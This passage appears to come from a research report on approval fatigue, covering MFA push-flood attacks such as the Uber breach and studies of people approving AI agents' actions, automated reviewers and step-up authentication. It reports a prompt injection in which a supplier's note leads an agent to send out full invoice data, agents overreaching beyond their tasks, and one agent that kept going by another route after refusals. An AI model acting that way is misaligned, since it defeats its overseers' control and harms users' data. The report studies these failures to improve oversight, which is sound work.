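Most of the users who accepted had received between one and five requests, and very few had received 20 to 50. Attackers evidently don't need to send many requests to succeed, but these figures don't show that long attacks are ineffective. Suppose that 14,000 of the attacks were short and 4% of them worked, while 1,000 were long and 19% worked. Short attacks would produce 560 approvals and long ones 190, so 5% of all attacks would succeed. Most approvals would follow only a few requests, even though a long attack was almost five times as likely to succeed.

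Cisco Talos also found that in 25% of the security incidents its team handled in early 2024, the underlying cause was that a user had accepted a false login request. IT Brew's *Push notification attacks are up but so is MFA adoption* (2024) describes this as users accepting unauthorised notifications "within 25% of engagements", which is easy to misread as a quarter of users. The figure is a share of incidents serious enough for a company to call in Cisco, which would rarely include attacks that users had stopped.

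### Floods of requests and the Uber breach

CISA warns that an attacker can send a user hundreds of approval requests in a short time. According to IT Brew, Microsoft saw about 6,000 such attempts a day between June 2022 and July 2023. These attempts are usually called "MFA fatigue", but the best-known case suggests that exhaustion only partly explains why victims give in.

In September 2022 an attacker broke into the internal systems of Uber, the ride-hailing company. Uber's *Security update* (2022) states that the attacker had probably bought a contractor's password after malicious software infected the contractor's personal device. The attacker tried to log in repeatedly. Each attempt sent the contractor an approval request, and the attacker was locked out until the contractor accepted one.

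The attacker then got into several Uber employees' accounts, gained access to tools such as Slack, and downloaded some internal messages and invoice information. At the time of the update, Uber had not seen any sign that the attacker had accessed users' accounts or the systems that run its apps.

Uber's account does not mention any direct contact between the attacker and the contractor. But InfoQ (2022) reports that the attacker claimed to have posed as Uber's IT staff on WhatsApp and told the contractor that the notifications would stop only if the contractor accepted one. Dark Reading also reports that the attacker posed as technical support after the contractor had blocked the earlier requests. The attacker's claim should be treated with some caution, but it is plausible because repeated approval requests could look like a fault that an IT department would fix.

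People may approve a false request for at least three reasons, which call for different remedies. Some approve by *reflex*, without noticing that anything is wrong, as habit and habituation would predict. This can happen at the first request, especially if the user is logging in at the time. Reflex is a less likely explanation for the Uber breach, because the contractor had already withheld approval several times, though a slip is still possible.

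Others approve a request because they *want the interruptions to stop*, even though they know something is odd. The risk should grow with the number of requests. Ending the requests would help these people, but a more eye-catching prompt would not, because they have already noticed the problem. Weinert points out that repeated requests mean the attacker has the right password. Microsoft's system can therefore mark an account as at risk when the user doesn't approve a suspicious login, and require a new password, which stops the attacker from triggering more requests.

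Finally, some people approve a request because of *deception*. They may read it carefully but believe a caller who says it is part of a repair. The four explanations of weakened responses don't cover this, because deception can work on the first request a person ever receives. Manuel, the bank customer in New Zealand, was similarly deceived when he approved a payment he thought was a receipt. Fewer prompts would not protect such people, but a firm could tell its staff that IT support will never ask them to approve a login they did not start.

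Many people ignore a false request until it expires. That keeps the attacker out for the moment, but nobody learns that the password has leaked. CISA advises organisations to investigate every denied request and to train staff to report requests they don't recognise.

### Typing the number instead of comparing it

With code comparison, the phone shows everything needed for approval, so an inattentive user can approve a login without looking at either code. With number matching, the user has to enter something that only the genuine login screen shows, which in Microsoft's version is a two-digit number. A random guess would be right about once in 100 tries, so inattention usually leads to a failed login.

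Suppose an attacker tries to log in at the same moment as the accounts clerk, as Jubur and colleagues simulated. The clerk may answer the attacker's request by mistake, but she will type the number from her own screen, so the attacker's login will fail even if she doesn't notice the difference. A third digit in the code would reduce the chance of a lucky guess to one in 1,000.

With number matching, an annoyed user also can't end a flood of requests just by approving one, because approval requires knowing the number. CISA notes that this makes sending many requests pointless.

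Deception is harder to prevent, because the attacker can see the number and send it to the user. Weinert argues that users should not accept a number that reaches them through another channel. But if the reports about Uber are right, the attacker was already messaging the contractor and would only have needed to include the two-digit number. A fake login page could also display the number from the real one. CISA therefore recommends number matching as an interim measure for organisations that cannot yet use phishing-resistant methods. Passkeys resist phishing because each one works only with the website or app it was created for.

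### Evidence since number matching became compulsory

In 2022, Weinert wrote that number matching, combined with details of the login's location and the app involved, had "eliminated" these attacks in live customer environments. Microsoft made number matching compulsory for push approvals in its own app the following year. Weinert published no data, and the effect of number matching alone is unknown because Microsoft had added both features. It is also unclear whether he meant that no attack succeeded or that attackers stopped trying. The claim is easy to believe for reflexive approvals, which number matching makes almost impossible, but less so for attacks that deceive the user.

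Later incident figures combine products that require a number with products that still accept a tap, so they cannot settle the question. They do show that false requests remained common. Cisco Talos (2025) ranked repeated push requests as the second most common type of attack on applications protected by multi-factor authentication in 2024, after trying likely passwords on many accounts.

According to DomainTools' summary of Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches, floods of login requests made up 14% of social-engineering incidents, in which attackers manipulate people instead of software. Social engineering was behind about 17% of that year's breaches. If the 14% also holds for breaches, about one breach in 40 involved such a flood.

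Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025. Attackers got in with stolen or guessed credentials in 13% of breaches, a smaller share than the year before. Its discussion of social engineering focuses on deception by phone and message, including cases where attackers flood an employee with unwanted email and then pose as help-desk staff offering to fix it. The reported approach to Uber's contractor was closely similar, but used login requests instead of emails.

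Verizon found that in simulated attacks, the median success rate was about 2% for campaigns using phones and 1.4% for those using email. The difference is uncertain because only 35 campaigns used phones, compared with 8,395 that used email. If number matching prevents people from approving requests by reflex or out of annoyance, attackers would likely rely more on deception. The recent incidents fit that prediction, but attackers may have had other reasons to change their methods.

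Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025) gives a much larger success rate, stating that multi-factor authentication can block over 99% of identity-based attacks. This is a good reason to use a second factor, but it is not evidence that people refuse false requests. According to Help Net Security's *What Microsoft’s 2025 report reveals about the new rules of engagement*, more than 97% of these attacks consist of guessing passwords, and an attacker who never finds the right password never triggers a request. A method that stopped all the guessing could therefore block 99% of attacks overall while letting through a third of the other attacks.

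### When an AI agent causes the request

People who receive a login request when they aren't logging in have a strong clue that it is false. Participants in the code-comparison experiment lacked this clue because they expected a request every time, which may explain much of the gap between the 50% of false requests they approved and Microsoft's 1%.

People overseeing AI agents mostly can't rely on this clue, because unexpected requests are normal for them. An agent needs approval when it reaches a sensitive action, which may be while the overseer is doing something else. In that respect, overseers are closer to the participants in the experiment than to Microsoft's users. Judging whether a command is safe is also harder than comparing two short codes. In Anthropic's study, few of the testers refused the planted dangerous command.

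Number matching would still help an organisation block requests from outsiders, who can't show a number on the overseer's screen. It would not block a harmful action by the overseer's own agent, because that request is genuine and comes with the right number.

Even without an attacker, an agent could also flood the overseer with requests if it kept retrying an action the overseer had refused. The overseer would have the number each time, so number matching would no longer prevent them from approving a request just to make the requests stop. An organisation could reduce this risk by making the agent wait or propose a different action after a refusal.

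## Studies of people approving AI agents' actions

Most studies of people overseeing AI agents date from 2026. Some cover permission prompts, and others cover reviews of code an agent has already written. People responded with a click or a written review, and they never had to prove their identity again to approve something. The studies therefore show how carefully people check an agent's actions, but not whether requiring that proof (step-up authentication) would make them more careful.

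### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic ran the largest test, with 1,053 paid testers, and published it in August 2026. The company hired them through a research vendor and had them do coding work in an environment set up for the study, so their own projects were never at risk. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. The command did not run, even if the tester approved it.

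The catch rate averaged 13.6%, but it was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

Habituation predicts such a decline, although impatience could also cause it. But about five in six testers who saw the dangerous command early also approved it, so repetition within the session can't be the main reason for the low catch rate. Some testers may have been in the habit of approving commands from their ordinary work. Others may have decided that a command couldn't do any harm in a test environment. By Herley's reasoning, they were right to approve it because they had nothing to lose. The dangerous command was also a rare target, appearing only once per session.

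The size of the decline is uncertain. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures describe different people, and Anthropic does not say whether the command's position was random. Even if it was, the late group could have been less careful from the start. Only sessions with more than 50 prompts can have a dangerous command after the fiftieth, and testers who approve everything immediately may get through more prompts in the time available. Anthropic also does not give the number of testers behind either figure.

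Anthropic also does not report how often the testers refused harmless commands. In ordinary use, people refuse about 3% of the agent's permission prompts. Someone who refused 3% at random, without reading them, would catch 3% of dangerous commands, so the late catch rate of 5% is barely better. The early rate of 17% suggests that at least some testers were reading the prompts at first.

An engineer working on a live customer database might do better than these testers, because a mistake would have consequences. But the testers knew it was an evaluation, which usually makes people more careful. The study is good evidence that people can approve an obviously dangerous command when they are busy with something else, but 13.6% is not a reliable estimate for any particular workplace.

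### The automated reviewer

Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, the automated check in its programming agent. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), the agent can read files and edit those inside the user's project without a check. Most other actions go to a second AI model, which sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. A fast first pass stops anything doubtful, and a slower second pass reconsiders only those actions. When auto mode blocks an action, the agent has to find another way or ask the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system goes back to asking the user about each action.

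Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%). Anthropic's figures also show how far the two kinds of reviewer overlapped:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

In this study, the testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode wrongly allowed. Adding their review after the automated check would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. But the testers also had to answer all the harmless prompts, and they did not know that anything depended on their answers. People might do better if they saw only the few requests that an automated check flagged as doubtful.

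According to the March post, auto mode missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent went beyond what an Anthropic employee wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could easily be 10% or 30%. The first pass alone missed 6.6% but stopped 8.5% of harmless actions, while the complete system stopped 0.4%. Anthropic accepted more misses in exchange for fewer interruptions. The 52 cases can't show whether people would have done better, because the company collected them partly from actions that employees had refused.

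In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. This supports the argument in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) that people must stay involved because only users know what they meant. An attacker who can manipulate the agent may also be able to manipulate the model that checks it.

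Wang and colleagues also found that 15 of the 21 agent products they examined in April 2026 asked people for approval while the agent was running. They take this as evidence that human participation is more reliable than any automated alternative. That evidence weakened four months later, when Anthropic made auto mode the default for most subscribers. Companies may also choose prompts because they are simple to build. Wang and colleagues are defending the need for human judgement rather than the current prompts, since they complain that constant requests turn users into "OK-button machines".

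Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged for review. An AI model graded these sessions and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users were not randomly assigned to a mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The safety system may also have flagged sessions in one mode more readily than those in the other.

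The day after Anthropic's August post, the programmer Simon Willison wrote on his blog that he had no doubt approval fatigue was real. He also noted that auto mode would have let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He asked for "more independent confirmation", mainly of a separate result in the post, that all 720 attempts to hijack the agent with hidden instructions had failed. His request applies equally to the study of testers, which Anthropic commissioned and published in support of a change to its own product.

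### Prompts that users switch off

In August, Anthropic reported that users approved 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in March. Users may have become less careful, or agents may have made fewer bad requests. Anthropic does not say whether it counted approvals the same way both times.

Users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval and 3% of single actions. Anthropic takes this difference as a sign that people scrutinise other kinds of request more closely than single actions. A plan describes everything the agent intends to do, while a permission prompt often shows one technical command in the middle of the work. However, people may also reject a safe plan because they would prefer a different approach.

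Many users avoid some or all of the prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. About 5% of users allowed every command. Another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because such a program can also delete files or send data. The share of users with any kind of rule was growing by about one percentage point a week, and 62% of users had at some point switched prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for commands.

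A catch rate measured on prompts excludes actions that run without a prompt. A quarter of sessions start with prompts off. If dangerous commands were equally common in those sessions and the others, and people refused 13.6% of those they saw, they would stop about 10% of all dangerous commands.

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files, including confirmed losses and weaknesses that had not yet caused harm. Automatic approval was one of the causes in 80 of them, and in 31 the user saw a prompt that gave too little information. For instance, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but whoever approves it also approves whatever the script contains.

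The reports can't show that turning off prompts makes harm more likely. The 80 cases are 28% of the total, close to the 25% of Claude Code sessions that start without prompts, so one would expect a similar number even if prompts made no difference. This comparison is rough because the two percentages cover different products and periods, and because people are more likely to report a dramatic loss than a small one. Zhong and colleagues conclude that frequent, uninformative prompts drive users to allow everything, which fits the usage data but is hard to establish from accident reports.

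### Reasons for approving without reading

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time.

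The interviewees' reasons resemble the explanations researchers have given for passwords and warnings. One said that reviewing every request was exhausting. Another had worried about permissions at first, but said that after many similar requests "I stopped caring". A third complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of using an agent to work faster. Several paid less attention when the agent ran in a closed environment where it could do little damage, which is reasonable if the environment really is closed.

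Deadlines also affected whether people read prompts. An interviewee with three hours to deliver a piece of work said, "I'm not going to read anything." This differs from fatigue, because the same person might read every prompt the next morning. An organisation that sent very few requests could therefore still see careless approvals if the requests arrived at a busy time.

In the survey, 76.6% of practitioners said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said they did so when a request was unexpected. These answers seem inconsistent with the behavior of Anthropic's testers, most of whom approved a clearly dangerous command. Some respondents probably overstated their care, as participants did in the code-comparison experiment. Another possible reason is that people must notice a request is risky before they can respond to the risk by looking harder.

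Salerno and colleagues warn software makers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference. A system that learned from past clicks might infer that a user wanted a kind of action approved automatically, when the user had only been tired or in a hurry. Refusals can also be ambiguous. After one interviewee refused several requests, the agent stopped asking but continued by another route, and the interviewee could not tell whether it was still complying with the refusal.

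These answers come from volunteers recruited through professional contacts and social media, so the percentages may not hold for practitioners in general. The answers are more useful as a list of reasons than as a measure of how common each reason is.

### Fewer prompts without better scrutiny

If too many prompts cause careless approval, removing some should help people judge the rest. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant attempted 18 actions, 11 of which the day's tasks required. The other seven were *overreach*, actions beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying travel insurance.

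One group approved or refused every action. In a second group, an AI model allowed eight actions by itself and passed ten to the participant, including all seven that overreached. Participants in the third group wrote their own rules before the day began, choosing whether the assistant could go ahead, had to ask, or must never act in each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

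| Group | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked | Overreach refused when a prompt appeared | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 18.0 | 60% | 60% | 142 s |
| Automated screening | 10.0 | 54% | 54% | 120 s |
| Participants' own rules | 10.9 | 40% | 33% | 129 s |

Compared with approving every action, the rules cut prompts by about 40% but blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They did not clearly save time once Yan included the time spent writing them.

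The rules offered little protection because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 they wrote, then usually said yes when prompted. Participants had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group. In 56 cases, a participant was prompted about an action they had earlier said the assistant should never take, and in 24 of those cases they approved it.

The refusal rate in the third group was low partly because participants who chose "never" for a category did not see prompts about it, so the remaining prompts went to more permissive people. But this can't explain the whole result, because the 40% in the table includes everything that a "never" rule blocked. Perhaps people who had written rules felt they had already dealt with the risk. That idea can't be tested with Yan's data, and participants in all three groups felt similarly in control.

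The results also do not support the rare-target account's prediction that people catch more bad requests when a filter removes harmless ones. Overreach made up 39% of the prompts in the first group, 70% in the second and about 52% in the third, but refusals were no more common in the second and third groups than in the first. This is weak evidence against the account, because overreach was common in every group.

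When participants had to decide on every action, 30 of 34 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, although nobody had asked it to. They may have considered the request and liked the idea. The share of overreach that people blocked is therefore only a rough measure of how often they noticed it, because the right decision depended partly on personal preference.

Participants spent about 11 minutes on the study and had no real money or messages at stake. Yan later enlarged the third group without random assignment, but the difference was slightly larger, at 25.0 points, among the 94 people from the original randomised sample. The experiment shows that reducing prompts does not by itself improve scrutiny, at least over a single short session. It did not test whether fewer prompts would preserve attention over months, when habituation should matter most.

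### Reviewing the code that agents write

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) uses a longer record of programmers reviewing agents' finished work. An agent submits a *pull request*, a proposed change to a program, and a person approves it, comments on it or asks for corrections. The study followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests in public software projects during 2025. Together they wrote 11,429 reviews over about seven months.

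Reviewers approved 27.9% of the proposals in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose less, from 30.1% to 36.8%. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between the first and last tenths, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval rates rose for 52% of reviewers, fell for 28%, and stayed the same for the rest.

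In the same projects, the approval rate for code written by people fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general. The agents' proposals did not get shorter, so smaller changes can't explain the rise in their approval rate.

The fall in comments fits both habituation and earned trust. The companies behind the agents updated them during 2025, and if the code improved, reviewers were right to approve more of it. Yu and colleagues favour habituation because they expect reviewers who had only gained trust to keep inspecting just as closely. But reviewers with good reason to trust the code also have good reason to spend less time on it, and better code leaves less to comment on. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality, which they would need to distinguish the two explanations.

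Even the later approval rate for code review is far below the 97% for permission prompts. The two rates are not directly comparable, because code review has its own conventions and a reviewer can comment without approving or refusing. But the difference is another reason not to assume that people respond to everything an agent does the way they respond to mid-task prompts.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each, with an agent to write the code. In two tasks the code was correct, in two it failed a visible check, and in two it passed the check but contained a hidden defect. The researchers had planted the defects, so they knew which code was bad. They told participants in the instructions that passing the check did not guarantee correct code.

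Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Asking overseers whether they had checked properly would therefore have revealed little about what they had missed.

Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though these groups had only six and seven people. Participants' experience with AI agents made no clear difference to how many they fixed. An alert overseer who can't tell whether a command is dangerous may therefore need training or a more qualified colleague rather than a more noticeable prompt.

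A visible failure seemed to sharpen participants' attention only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the defect. The second figure comes from six people, and some tasks were much harder than others, although the difference remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for difficulty. If the pattern holds, catching a false request would make an overseer more careful with the next request but not with later ones.

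Feedback may have had a more lasting effect. After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Practice could also explain the improvement, since there was no comparison group without feedback.

### Clearer prompts

Even a careful reader sometimes can't tell from an approval prompt that an action is harmful. In an example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and file name look right, and the request doesn't show that the file contains data the user said not to send.

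Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of prompt on 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 for each kind. Every volunteer judged six harmless requests and six harmful ones.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 45.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 56.7% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 67.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
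| The same facts, with a summary of the consequence | 75.8% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from the full log, which raised the catch rate by 22.5 percentage points over a short description. The summary, which told volunteers that the file came from the full invoice data, added another 8.3 points. That second gain is uncertain, because the adjusted estimate ranges from 19.7 points fewer harmful approvals to 3.8 points more. When the harm depended on a chain of earlier steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with or without the summary.

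People are more likely to catch a bad request when the prompt is clearer, but they take longer to decide. Volunteers who saw the summary took about 17 seconds longer per decision than those who saw the short description, which would add about 28 minutes a day at 100 decisions a day. They also refused more harmless requests. A detailed prompt is therefore easier to justify for a rare, high-stakes action than for every command.

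A summary can also mislead people if it is incomplete or wrong. The program that would write it detected 89.2% of harmful cases in a separate test, and a volunteer who relied on an incomplete summary might not look at the log at all. Hossain and colleagues therefore link each statement to the recorded events behind it, but they did not test whether people would notice an incorrect statement.

Even with the short description, volunteers refused 45% of harmful requests, more than three times the rate among Anthropic's testers. The comparison is rough because the requests were different, and the volunteers also had far more favourable conditions. Judging requests was their only task, half of the requests were harmful, and each person saw only 12 after two practice trials. The experiment shows that people judge better when they have the relevant facts and are paying attention. People who had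 seen a full log a hundred times could find it as easy to ignore as a short description.

### What proof of identity would add

An approval given without proof of identity may not come from a person. Manji (2026), in *Who Approved This?*, describes a London start-up where AI agents worked through employees' accounts. In less than three weeks, the technical lead's account approved 86 proposed changes, and an agent submitted every approval. The lead had made some of these decisions and left others to the agent, but the records do not show which.

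Step-up authentication that only a person could complete would have shown that the lead was present for each approval, but not that the lead had read the change.

None of these researchers compared a fingerprint check with a click for the same request, so it is unclear whether a fingerprint check would have made Anthropic's testers look more closely. It might help by marking an action as unusual, since practitioners say they look harder at unexpected and privileged requests. But it might also reassure people that the system had already dealt with the danger. Similar reassurance is one possible reason Yan's participants approved more overreach after writing their own rules.

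## How often to demand step-up from people overseeing AI agents

An organisation that makes overseers prove their identity before an agent's riskiest actions has to decide how often to ask. Most official limits for ordinary logins set the longest time a system may go without asking again. They are meant to detect when a user has left, and do little to keep repeated prompts from wearing down a user's attention.

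### Limits for ordinary logins

NIST's session limits range from 30 days for the least sensitive accounts to 12 hours at the highest level. Only the 12-hour limit is compulsory, though every system must set some overall limit. The rest are recommendations, including the inactivity limits of one hour at the middle level and 15 minutes at the highest. After an inactivity timeout, a password or fingerprint may be enough to resume at the middle level, but the user has to repeat the full login at the highest.

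NIST's reasons for its time limits are to confirm that the person is still present and to avoid asking so often that people find workarounds. It cites no user data for these reasons. An earlier draft, available from OpenID Foundation Japan, required a new login at the middle level after 12 hours, or after 30 minutes of inactivity. The final guidelines, published in July 2025, doubled both limits and made them recommendations. Such a large change suggests that NIST based the numbers on judgements about risk and convenience rather than on evidence of when behaviour changes.

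Session limits also work poorly for agents. An overseer who logs in at nine in the morning satisfies a 12-hour limit until nine in the evening, whatever the agent does in between. The inactivity limit is meant to measure the user's activity, but an agent working overnight in its overseer's session could keep the session active after the overseer has left. NIST does forbid services from treating an access token, which lets a program act for a user, as proof that the user is present, because a token can stay valid long after the user has left.

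Microsoft's 90-day default instead relies on asking users to sign in again when something changes. A new password, a disabled account or a device that breaks company rules ends the session early. Microsoft warns about people entering credentials "without thinking" and says its research shows that its recommended settings are right for most organisations. It gives no data, so an outsider can't tell whether the research measured mistakes, complaints or only the number of logins.

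Microsoft's customers can require a fresh login "every time" for sensitive actions. *Prompt users for reauthentication on sensitive apps and high-risk actions* (Weinert and Cizer Kobrinsky, 2024) gives the example of a wire transfer, where the user must log in again with a phishing-resistant method before sending any amount. Microsoft advises using such policies sparingly, arguing that too many prompts can cause fatigue and make phishing easier, but again it cites no measurements.

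The setting's name is also a poor guide to how often people are prompted. In the comments under the 2024 announcement, one administrator reported a prompt for every privileged role they activated, while another saw a new prompt only 10 to 15 minutes after signing in. Both were testing a preview, but their experience is a reason to count the prompts staff actually receive. Settings can also interact, so if an organisation makes browsers remember a login for 14 days, Office programs may start asking people to log in more often than the usual once every 90 days.

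The European Union has gone further and limited how often banks may ask customers to authenticate when they use apps that show their accounts at several banks in one place. Previously, banks could let customers see their balance and recent transactions without strong authentication if they asked for it at least every 90 days. Some banks asked more often, and some at every visit. Even on the 90-day cycle, a customer with accounts at five banks had to authenticate about 20 times a year, often on different dates for each bank.

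The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) of 3.8.2022 amending the regulatory technical standards* (2022) extended the interval between authentications to 180 days. When a customer uses such an app, the bank may not ask for authentication sooner unless it has evidence of unauthorised or fraudulent access. The change took effect on 25 July 2023, according to FIN's *SCA amendments to apply from 25 July 2023* (2022).

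The reasons for the change from 90 to 180 days were "undesirable friction" for customers and harm to the apps that compete with banks. The European Banking Authority, which drafted the change, received 1,278 responses to a four-week consultation, according to its *Final Report on draft RTS amending the RTS on SCA&CSC* (2022). Some respondents wanted to keep 90 days, others wanted a year or more, and some wanted no renewal, which the law did not allow. The authority decided that 180 days struck a good balance. The responses are evidence of what customers and firms wanted, but the authority's reasoning includes no measurement of how carefully customers authenticate at either interval.

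The interval may change again, because the EU is replacing its payments law. Berryman (2026), in *Two EU sites, two clocks*, reports that the Council, which represents member governments, adopted its position on 29 October 2026. But the choice between two and four checks a year matters little to an overseer who may face that many in an hour.

### Step-up designs for agents

Proposals for agents mostly call for step-up authentication when an action looks risky, rather than at fixed intervals. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a report for the login standards body OpenID Foundation, warns that one person could have dozens of agents making thousands of decisions a day. For instance, a marketing analyst might tell an agent to move an advertising budget to wherever it attracts the most clicks. The agent could make hundreds of changes within seconds, and an analyst who had to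 approve each one would soon do so by reflex.

South therefore proposes setting limits in advance for routine actions, such as a maximum budget or a list of approved targets. When an action looks unusual, the system would ask a person, using a standard called Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA). The login service sends the person's own device a request with a short message about the action. The agent can carry on with other work while it waits. The person authenticates and approves or refuses, and the agent learns the result.

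Because the agent doesn't have to stop, the overseer can answer at a convenient moment. This should reduce the kind of interruption that NIST's employees complained about in their diaries. But it also lets requests pile up, and an overseer who opens eight of them after lunch may no longer remember what the tasks were for.

South also suggests limiting an agent's credential by the number of operations instead of by time. An overseer might authorise 20 invoices, for example, and authenticate again before the twenty-first. This caps the damage however fast the agent works, whereas a one-hour limit could still allow a great deal of it. The disadvantage is that the overseer approves the invoices before seeing them.

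For the most serious actions, some companies propose requiring approval with a hardware security key. Kaul, of IBM, describes such a system in an article written with Yubico, which makes these keys. When an IBM agent proposes an action, a policy engine lets it through if it is routine. If it is high-risk, the login company Auth0 sends the responsible person a CIBA request such as "Approve $500,000 transfer to Vendor X", which the person reviews and approves by tapping the key. Kaul's examples of high-risk actions include transfers above a set amount, payments to new recipients, access to very sensitive documents, and code releases to critical systems.

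Kaul writes that the tap proves the approver's presence and identity, and that nobody can reuse the approval later. An article on the FIDO Alliance's website goes further, claiming that a touch on one of Yubico's keys proves a human "consciously authorized that specific action". The signature can tie the touch to one action, but it cannot show that the person was thinking about it. A touch alone also doesn't show who touched the key, which is why passkey systems can also require a PIN or fingerprint.

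*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, November 2026), a design paper, combines advance limits with step-up. The overseer uses a passkey to sign a *mandate*, which lists the services the agent may use, the actions it may take there, the actions that need fresh approval, and an expiry date. The agent does routine work under the mandate. Before an action that needs fresh approval, such as publishing a software package, the overseer's device shows a summary, and the overseer signs to approve that action alone.

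Ganesan has not built the full system, and acknowledges that "step-up approvals invite approval fatigue" and that only user studies can show whether people review such prompts carefully. Ganesan expects the design to block a worm that spread by stealing developers' credentials and publishing infected packages, partly because every publication would need a person's approval, which malicious software could not forge. But if attackers hijacked the agent itself and made it ask to publish an infected package, a developer who approved by reflex would supply a genuine signature.

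No published study appears to have measured how people's attention to these step-ups declines. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tested several designs, but its approvers were language models, and it leaves fatigue as an open problem.

### An estimate for 200 requests a day

Without such a study, an organisation can only borrow figures from related ones. Suppose an overseer receives 200 requests a day, with harmful ones equally likely at any point. Suppose also that the overseer performs like Anthropic's paid testers, catching 17% of harmful requests among the first 50 and 5% after that. The average catch rate is:

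(50 × 0.17 + 150 × 0.05) / 200 = 0.08

Now suppose the organisation demands step-up for the ten riskiest actions and lets the other 190 run without asking. With only ten requests, the overseer's catch rate stays at 17%. If those ten include a share *s* of all harmful actions, the overseer catches 0.17 × *s* of the total. This is better than asking about everything when:

*s* > 0.08 / 0.17 = 0.47

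The ten requests must therefore include more than 47% of the harmful actions. Ten requests chosen at random would include 5% on average, so the organisation needs a risk ranking that is more than nine times better than chance.

Asking less often also saves time. Push approvals took students at Irvine an average of 7.82 seconds. At that pace, 200 requests take about 26 minutes and ten take 78 seconds, but 7.82 seconds leaves little time to read each request. In an experiment by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers who saw a full log and a summary of the consequence took a median of about 33 seconds per decision. At that rate, ten requests would take five and a half minutes, which is easy to justify, while 200 would take an hour and 51 minutes, which few employers would pay for.

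The 47% depends heavily on the inputs:

| Assumption changed | Catch rate when asked about everything | Catch rate on the riskiest ten | Share of harmful actions the ten must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 17% | 47% |
| 100 requests a day | 11% | 17% | 65% |
| 1,000 requests a day | 5.6% | 17% | 33% |
| Fewer requests do not improve attention | 8% | 8% | 100% |
| The ten requests are much clearer | 8% | 76% | 11% |
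| Attention falls steeply after the first ten | 8% | 45% | 18% |

The fourth row describes a real possibility, since asking less often did not make participants in Yan's experiment more careful. But they all saw far fewer than 50 prompts, and asking less often should help most with people who would otherwise see hundreds.

The 76% in the fifth row is the catch rate for volunteers who saw the log and summary. An overseer at work would probably do worse. Clearer requests might also improve the catch rate for someone who sees all 200, at least early in the day.

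The last row shows why the estimate can't establish that ten is the right number. If people catch a steady 17% of the first 50 harmful requests, asking about the riskiest 50 actions must catch at least as much harm as asking about the riskiest ten, because the longer list includes the shorter one. But the catch rate could also average 17% if it fell steeply, such as from 45% for the first ten requests to 10% for the next 40. Suppose the riskiest ten actions include 60% of the harm and the riskiest 50 include 80%. With a steady rate, ten requests would catch 10.2% of the harm and 50 would catch 13.6%. With the steep decline, ten would catch 27% and 50 would still catch 13.6%. Anthropic's published figures fit both cases, so they can't show which policy is better.

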